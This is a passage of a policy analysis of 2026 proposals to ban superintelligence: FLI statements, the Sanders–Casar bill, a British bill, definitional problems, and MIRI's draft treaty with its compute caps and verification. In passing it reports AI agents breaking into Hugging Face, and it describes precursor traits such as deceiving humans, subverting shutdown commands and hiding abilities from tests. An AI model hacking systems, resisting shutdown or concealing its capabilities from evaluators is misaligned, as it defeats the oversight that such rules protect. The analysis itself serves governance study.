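The demands became firmer in September, during the UN General Assembly. By then AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) of 24 September called on every country to license AI systems before both development and release, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. It also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to a country's market.

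Control over market access gives the plan a means of enforcement that the declaration lacks. A country with no frontier laboratory can't stop Americans from training a model, but it can refuse to let them sell it there. The threat is weak from one small country and much stronger if a large group of countries acts together. Even then, a company could develop a self-improving system for its own use without selling it.

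Four days later, Brakel's *Statement* (2026) called on countries to press companies to "immediately limit" self-improvement until research had made it safe. This is milder than Aguirre's halt, and the limit could be lifted, whereas the declaration rules out autonomous self-improvement altogether. Brakel also asked governments to invest in hardware verification so that the United States and China could eventually make a deal.

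The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just proposed letting inspectors test their systems on site. Brakel called this an excellent first step but insisted that governments must not build "a liability shield for these companies". Such a shield would protect a company from lawsuits, perhaps in return for accepting inspections. Suppose an approved model later helps criminals to shut down a hospital. With a shield, the patients could not sue the developer, and the inspectors' mistake would become the patients' loss. Without one, the developer still has a reason to look for dangers that the inspectors missed. (The declaration's own principle called "No Liability Shield" deals with a different problem, companies that blame their AI system to escape responsibility.)

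By November FLI's leaders were criticising Anthropic by name, and Tegmark and Aguirre signed an open statement against the company with the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI. In FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, Aguirre said Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and push for a law making its competitors stop too. FLI cited Anthropic's disclosure to investors that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and a finding by the evaluator METR that AI had nearly doubled the company's rate of progress.

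FLI's 2023 letter had asked for a pause that included "all key actors", but Aguirre now wanted Anthropic to stop first and lobby for a law afterwards. Anthropic's June proposal depended on laboratories being able to check on one another. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals carried on, superintelligence might not arrive much later. Aguirre's position is easier to defend if Anthropic's work is making its rivals move faster, as Tegmark alleged when he accused it of "driving the race".

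### Does the wide agenda help the ban?

Campaigners have a practical reason to combine superintelligence with more familiar concerns. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists that signed the declaration, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Weingarten thought her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself, but that legislators would be nervous if it joined forces with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives.

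Some of the concerns also overlap. Tegmark told AFP that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job" (*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). A union that wants to protect its members' jobs therefore has a reason to oppose superintelligence, even if it thinks human extinction is unlikely. If governments adopted the declaration's rules on liability and prior review, developers of highly autonomous systems would face new obstacles even without a ban.

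But FLI had already won over its best-known political supporters without the wide agenda. Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice and Johnnie Moore had all signed the October statement, which did not mention children or bailouts. The declaration mainly added organisations, some of which have large memberships and lobbying experience.

It is unclear how strongly those organisations support the prohibition. In the New Orleans version, the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour movement, published a supplementary statement that affirms the five headings and adds eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights, but doesn't mention superintelligence. The statement also stresses the limitations of AI and the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require, whereas FLI warns of a runaway to superintelligence.

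FLI's own publicity often leaves out the prohibition as well. Hardin's announcement of the declaration highlights personhood, labelling and criminal liability. After the midterm elections, Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, declared in *Statement* (2026) that the pro-human movement was winning, and criticised AI companies over AI companions for children, lost jobs and unwanted data centres. He did not mention superintelligence or self-improvement, and he gave no evidence that AI was the issue that decided the results. Alex Bores, one of the Assembly's speakers, had lost a congressional primary centred on AI safety that June.

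The danger for FLI is that legislators could satisfy many of its allies without stopping the development of superintelligence. A law could require companies to label AI content and test chatbots for their effects on teenagers, such as suicidal thoughts. Companies could comply fully and continue towards superintelligence, because those tests would not measure whether a model can automate AI research. FLI would have helped to pass a useful law, but parents' groups and teachers might then have less reason to keep campaigning.

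The Assembly is some evidence against this fear, since Sanders demanded a ban on superintelligence there in front of people who had come for other reasons. Garcia also told Axios that she would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's safety online. The coalition will face a harder test if Congress offers it good laws on both children's safety and liability, but no limit on superintelligence.

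## Bills to ban superintelligence and the problem of defining it

In September 2026 legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence. FLI's October 2025 statement had not specified exactly what a government should forbid. People could go to prison under the American bill, so its drafters had to be more specific.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders referred to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the sponsors had not yet released the full text. They introduced it on 23 September, the day before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington.

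The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers superintelligence and any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify its own functions.

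Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. Because the ban covers possession and funding, it could be broken by people outside AI laboratories, such as an investor or a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach that total in less than 12 days. The threshold is a hundredth of the training cap in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. It equals the level at which he wanted developers to start reporting their models.

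The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers could do little to meet that condition. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also need to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

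*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, sets out the penalties. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", an informal term for dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

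The department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. According to the summary, export controls are another way to stop other countries from building it. The American ban would apply even before any of these agreements was reached.

| Question | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Any person or company under American law |
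| What is to stop? | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait; for a time, work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |
| For how long? | The ban is permanent; the pause is temporary |
| What would end the restriction? | For the ban, only another act of Congress; for the pause, a staffed department with rules in place |
| Who enforces it? | A Department of Artificial Intelligence and the criminal courts |

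### Supporters and critics in America

Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". His endorsement is weaker than it sounds because the bill's ban has no end date.

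The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without such a deal, but answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address what China would do in the meantime.

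Gary Marcus, who had signed FLI's 2023 pause letter and later complained that too little had come of it, opposed the bill on the day the sponsors announced it. He could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, and had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) argued that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would guarantee that America fell behind. He also thought the sponsors neglected the harm AI is already doing and were naive about how hard it is to measure what AI can do.

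On 3 September two other representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal agency to write guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that companies would not have to follow the guidelines.

### The British bill

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. MPs often use it to draw attention to a subject, because few of these bills pass.

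Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). The lawmakers came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing".

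The second request matters more than the first, because a British ban could do little by itself to prevent superintelligence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move any forbidden work to another country. A ban might still help Britain persuade other governments, since a government asking for a treaty is more credible if it has already accepted the restriction itself.

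The government refused to support the bill, saying it was not the right approach.

### Did FLI support the bills?

FLI does not appear to have endorsed either one. The campaign group ControlAI published the British letter. FLI hosted Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly eight days before he introduced his bill, but it also hosted people with other aims. U.S. law lets charities support legislation within limits, so it did not require FLI to stay silent.

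In March 2026, Sanders drafted a moratorium on building AI data centres and justified it by quoting FLI's 2023 pause letter and 2025 statement (Office of Sen. Sanders, 2026). The quotation from the 2025 statement includes FLI's two conditions for lifting a prohibition, but the ban Sanders proposed six months later does not include them.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because Congress can repeal any law and FLI's sentence never required anyone to lift the ban once its conditions were met. If Congress passed the Sanders bill and repealed it only after scientists and the public were satisfied, it would have done what FLI asked.

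The bill is harder to reconcile with a passage by Aguirre that Marcus recommended to the sponsors. Aguirre would let developers build AI with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy if they could show "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Under the bill, a company that could show this would still have to persuade Congress to change the law. Marcus did not present the passage as a comment on the bill. On 24 September, the day after the bill was introduced, Aguirre asked countries for licensing and a halt to recursive self-improvement. These requests overlap with the bill but don't amount to supporting it.

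### The wording of the definitions

The sponsors' own definition changed in September. Senator Josh Hawley had used yet another definition in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a September 2025 U.S. Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI. Quotation marks in the table indicate exact wording.

| Text | How good the AI must be | At what |
|---|---|---|
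| FLI's statement, October 2025 | "significantly outperform all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September 2026, as Stan reported it | Better than human cognitive performance | Most domains or tasks |
| Hawley's bill, as summarised by LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* | Match or exceed human cognition | Most domains |

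FLI's definition is by far the narrowest. An AI would not meet it by equalling the best human, or by beating every human at two thirds of cognitive tasks. The sponsors' summary sets a much lower standard. "Match" requires only equality, and "human" could mean an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. A "broad range" might be ten occupations out of hundreds. The bill of 23 September is narrower than the summary because a system must exceed human performance in most domains, but it doesn't require the system to outperform all humans.

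The summary also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach this level. Aguirre used the same word in his definition of autonomy, and it causes the same difficulty here.

Both the summary and the bill contain a separate test of whether a system can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. FLI listed disempowerment as a danger of superintelligence but did not include it in the definition. The test could cover a system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but poor at most other work. Hawley's definition, by contrast, might exclude a brilliant system that only answers questions, because it adds that a system can act autonomously for long periods and might modify itself to escape human control.

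Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office, whose looser description includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". A fairly weak system might be able to subvert a shutdown command.

### A leading model under each definition

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good test case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the model's scores on two well-known tests. With tools, it correctly answered 74.2% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, which are very difficult and come from many academic disciplines. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional.

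Under FLI's definition, this is not superintelligence. The model did worse than a professional on 58.7% of the projects, and a system that significantly outperforms all humans would rarely do worse than one freelancer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score of 74.2% is probably higher than any single person could get, because nobody is an expert in every field the exam covers. But specialists wrote the questions and know the answers, so at least one human did better on each of the 25.8% that the model got wrong.

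The sponsors' September summary may already cover the model, though a judge could reasonably decide either way. The model answers hard questions in a broad range of disciplines better than nearly everyone, and it matches professionals on about two projects in five. If "human performance" means an average adult's, a prosecutor would have a strong case. If it means a professional's, the case is weaker, because the overall score doesn't show how many kinds of work the successful projects came from. The company could also argue that a model which fails most of its assignments doesn't match human performance.

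The bill's main definition, as reported, probably does not cover the model yet. To exceed humans on most tasks, the model would have to do better than them on more than half the projects, and its 41.3% score includes projects where it only matched them. But this could change quickly, since the best agent scored only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic was already selling in September 2026, scored about 21%. A somewhat better successor to Fable 5.2 might pass 50%, although the index covers only the kinds of work that people give to remote freelancers.

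Even if the model falls outside the main definition, the list of precursor traits may cover it. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Politicians' descriptions don't bind a court, but there is other evidence, including METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. A company might dispute that this counts as "greatly" accelerating research. It would have more trouble denying that its model can deceive, if that ability is all the bill means by deception, because any good chatbot can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel.

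The broad American text may forbid products that people already use. FLI's definition does not cover those products, but it is very hard to apply in time. Someone has to build a system and test it against the best people in many fields to find out whether it outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 shows how little warning there might be, since one company roughly doubled its score on the index within a few months.

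Even then, the result would depend on how the testers ran the model. Fable 5.2 had tools for the exam and worked at a high-effort setting on the freelance projects. With less help or less time to think, it would presumably score lower, so legislators would have to decide which setting counts. Neither benchmark covers the disempowerment test. Evaluators can't safely stage the overthrow of a government, so they would have to infer the ability from smaller tests of hacking, planning and persuasion.

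This uncertainty is serious because, according to Reason, the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People are generally reckless if they know about a substantial risk and take it anyway. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 15% chance that the next model will be able to automate AI research, trains it, and finds that it can. The engineer may have committed a crime without intending to build such a model. Cautious companies would therefore stop well short of the legal limit. Supporters may welcome this, but the bill would in practice prohibit more than its definition covers.

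### Ways round the definition

Legislators can instead regulate something that is easier to observe than superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill itself does this in several ways.

A compute threshold has the great advantage that a company knows before training whether it will cross the line. The bill uses one for its pause, and MIRI's draft treaty also relies on thresholds. But a threshold goes out of date as methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take

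10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in three years, which is below the bill's limit. The threshold also misses improvements that developers make after training, such as better software for letting a model work by itself. And it would stop a very large model that did nothing but forecast the weather.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what people fear more directly. Testers can check whether a model can break into a practice network or give useful advice on making a pathogen without settling whether it is superintelligent. Hawley's bill relies on evaluation, and a rival House proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combines a definition of "catastrophic risk" with independent verification organisations. A summary from Rep. Obernolte's office lists the terms that proposal defines, and superintelligence is not among them. Tests find only what testers look for, and a model that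 can detect a test may not show everything it can do. Tests also require a model that has been at least partly trained. Developers can test during training and stop early, but an ability may appear between one test and the next.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a failed test would not necessarily mean destroying the model. But some dangerous abilities are hard to remove without weakening useful ones. Defenders need to find the same software flaws that attackers use, so a model that can no longer find them is also less useful for repairing them.

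Another option is to ban certain designs and methods. Regulators could prohibit systems that rewrite their own functions, or forbid companies to let AI run the research on its successor. Inspectors could then check how a company works without measuring how intelligent its model is. Casar moved towards this approach in November, when he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. But his September bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so lawmakers would still have to write the test of human involvement that the Pro-Human AI Declaration lacks. Such a ban would also miss a superintelligence that people built by hand or by a method the law didn't list.

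Review before development doesn't require an exact definition of superintelligence, because officials would judge the danger of each plan. The bill requires companies to submit plans in advance, and under Aguirre's passage, they would also have to prove their case to an independent authority. But review has the same weakness as the licensing agency that Tegmark described to Ball, because nobody can yet calculate a new model's risks in advance. It would also miss secret projects, whose developers would never submit a plan.

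Aguirre would exempt from review narrow tools and systems "significantly below the current frontier" in programming, cyber and autonomous abilities. Regulators would not have to define superintelligence, but the exemption would depend on what the best model can do. If the authority approves a much stronger model, or a foreign company builds one, anyone may develop equivalents of today's leading models without review, because they will fall well below the new frontier.

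These methods work better together. A law could require a plan from any developer above a low compute threshold, use tests during training to catch abilities that the plan did not predict, and ban automated AI research to slow the changes that regulators find hardest to follow. Such a law would create a licensing system with some prohibited activities, much like Aguirre's 2025 proposal, and could omit the word "superintelligence".

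### The bills' prospects

By early December 2026 neither bill had become law. The American bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, faced "long odds" from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But Steinhauser's reaction suggests that even people who fear superintelligence may not vote for a ban this broad, and Trump, who has rejected calls for more oversight, could veto it.

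In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. It would also be closer to what FLI's leaders were asking for that autumn. Sanders wants the subject raised in the next presidential campaign. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying that candidates have "got to start talking about it now".

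The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule come after other private members' bills, and if time runs out, one MP's objection stops a bill from advancing without a debate. Without the government's support, Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law.

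## MIRI's draft treaty and the problem of verifying and enforcing a ban

A national law against superintelligence would leave every other country free to build it. In November 2025, the month after FLI published its statement, four MIRI researchers drafted a treaty to close that gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes FLI's demand and describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. The researchers call its numbers guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

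MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test for. Inspectors wouldn't need to, because the draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Most disputes would therefore be about things people can count, such as chips and FLOP.

### How the treaty would work

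The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to cover every country. Other countries would have a reason to join because only members could operate large numbers of AI chips.

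America and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might never formally join. MIRI points out that Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

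The limits on training are as follows.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer uses only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, though the technical body may exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

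The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Many of those models are freely available online, so the draft treaty would not ban people from running them. The rule in the last row of the table would limit how much people could improve them.

Governments would also have to find the chips. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site, but could still use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would have 120 days to register these clusters, and would then need approval to move or destroy any of their chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

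The figure of 16 is meant to make illegal training on unmonitored chips very slow. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 16 of them run at 40% of full speed, they perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate, they pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but take about five years to pass 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume that the chips run at 50% of full speed and use a less precise number format that doubles their output, which shortens the times to 7.3 days and two years.

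The treaty would also restrict research, since better methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute. It covers research on training general AI, spreading a training run across many small sites, and designing or improving AI chips. Members would have to forbid the most dangerous of this work, including teaching and publishing it, and monitor the rest. Work on particular applications, such as finding new drugs, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

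If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for inspections on a member's own territory, so China and America could each block inspections at home. Both countries would also use their own spies and satellites, and neither could veto the other's use of them.

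If a country refused to comply, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

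| Question | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | All states, led by the United States and China |
| What is to stop? | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large clusters of unmonitored chips, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| For how long? | No end date |
| What would end the restriction? | A decision by the Executive Council |
| Who enforces it? | National governments, with an international technical body |

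In the later conference version, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions the council might wait for before lifting the ban. These include a field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. They don't mention public support, which is one of FLI's two conditions. Under this treaty, the United States and China could lift the ban even if most people still opposed lifting it.

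### How quickly would a cap go out of date?

Like the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, the treaty's cap would allow more capable models as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that needed 27 times as much compute at the start. The unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need about 67 days, instead of five years, to match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do when the treaty began. To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to 0.6, less than a single H100. Scher and colleagues accept that this would eventually mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. Their main reason for restricting research is that they doubt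 such monitoring could be done and think it would be wrong.

Other estimates of the historical rate are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a survey revised in February 2026, collects three.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: required compute halves every 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 27 times |
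| Dario Amodei's guess, 2025 | 4 times | 64 times |

All three predate the faster progress of 2026. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Two days later, in METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

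This doesn't mean that the compute needed for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company spends more compute, and OpenAI's models differ in size as well as in method. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI used little test data.

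METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides separate evidence of faster progress. It is the source of the near-doubling that FLI cited, and it covers progress on well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR did not measure how much compute a given ability requires. But if efficiency gains had also doubled in speed, from threefold a year to threefold every six months, a capped run after three years would match one 729 times larger at the start.

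Other evidence suggests that the multiplier for a capped run would be smaller than 27. Many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so developers under a cap would miss some of the benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested six years of public methods on runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44, or a little under twofold a year. After three years at that rate, a capped run would be equivalent to one about seven times larger at the start.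 However, the test runs were at least 100,000 times smaller than the treaty's cap, and the study left out the secret methods of the leading companies.

Threefold a year is therefore still a reasonable planning figure for the treaty, but drafters should not treat it as an upper bound. Even at that rate, the cap that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 was about three times looser a year later, before any government had considered adopting it.

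Pachocki proposes limiting loss instead of compute. Developers would agree not to go below a set loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limit would not loosen as methods improved, because a more efficient method would bring a developer to it sooner. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In those years the company improved its models mostly through later training, especially in reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

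In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into units in its own way. The treaty's separate limit on further training covers part of what loss does not measure, so the two together would be harder to evade than either alone.

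### What inspectors could use now

By late 2025 governments had good tools for finding large data centres but much weaker ones for checking what the chips inside were doing. The table summarises the position at that time, based mainly on the assessment by Scher and colleagues.

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | In use | They reliably reveal only sites with about 10,000 chips or more |
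| Inspectors, cameras and seals | In routine use at nuclear sites | Inspectors need physical access to the chips |
| Slow cables between chips, which allow a model to run but not to train | Feasible with existing equipment | New training methods might need less bandwidth |
| Location tracking through chip software | Chips have some of the necessary security features, but no tracking software | Owners can refuse the update, and a government could probably defeat it |
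| Tamper-resistant controls built into chips | Designs and early research | Two to five years from being ready |

The last estimate comes from a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the following year, so they thought secure chips were still two to five years away, which would mean late 2027 to late 2030. Cruder controls might take only months, and engineers might need another year or two to refit older chips. Until then, the treaty depends on human inspectors in data centres. If they can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch it off.

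Nuclear inspection shows that such a system can work on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. AI chips are harder to inspect because the same chip can run a chatbot or train a new model. A camera can show that nobody has removed the chip, but not what it is being used for.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes tracking new chips by having companies document every transfer along the supply chain and inspectors audit stocks at the factories. It also suggests shared export controls, but warns that these would be hard to protect against a country that later decided to break the agreement.

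### The inspection proposals of September 2026

Amodei and Altman made their proposal for on-site inspectors in September 2026. The same month, several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, asking for an international institution to govern AI. FLI's Brakel also welcomed their request.

Inspectors like these would test models that a company had agreed to show them, and they might well find dangerous abilities that the company had missed. They wouldn't search for chips that a company or government had hidden, as the treaty's inspectors would. An international institution could do that, but only if countries gave it the right to enter their data centres, and it would be of little use for this unless the United States and China took part.

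METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of what voluntary access achieves. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. They could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

The treaty would make this conflict between openness and secrecy much worse. For any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. A government that learned its rival's best methods this way could more easily cheat, or race ahead if the treaty collapsed.

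### Hidden sites

Small sites are hard to find but still large enough to break the treaty. The next table gives the authors' estimates of how fast a site could pass the upper limit and their views on how easily governments could find it.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
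| 100 | 4 months | Poor below this size |

A thousand H100s use about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which would not stand out at an ordinary factory. MIRI also estimates that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records would miss many chips. Although the treaty allows 120 days for registering every cluster, MIRI's timetable gives governments two years to find the smallest ones.

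Secret sites are a moderate danger while the ban on research holds and a serious one if it fails. The treaty's cap is deliberately low, and passing it would not by itself produce a superintelligence. A thousand hidden chips would need about 32 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of Aguirre's cap. But if the research ban failed and methods became 27 times more efficient, the same chips could do equivalent work in 14 months.

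Scher and colleagues rely heavily on whistleblowers to make up for weak detection. Even a secret project needs engineers and technicians, some of whom may fear superintelligence, and treaty members would have to offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues concede that it is "hard to predict" how well all this would work, and they foresee that leaders who suspected a secret project might be tempted to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence first.

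### Research that needs little compute

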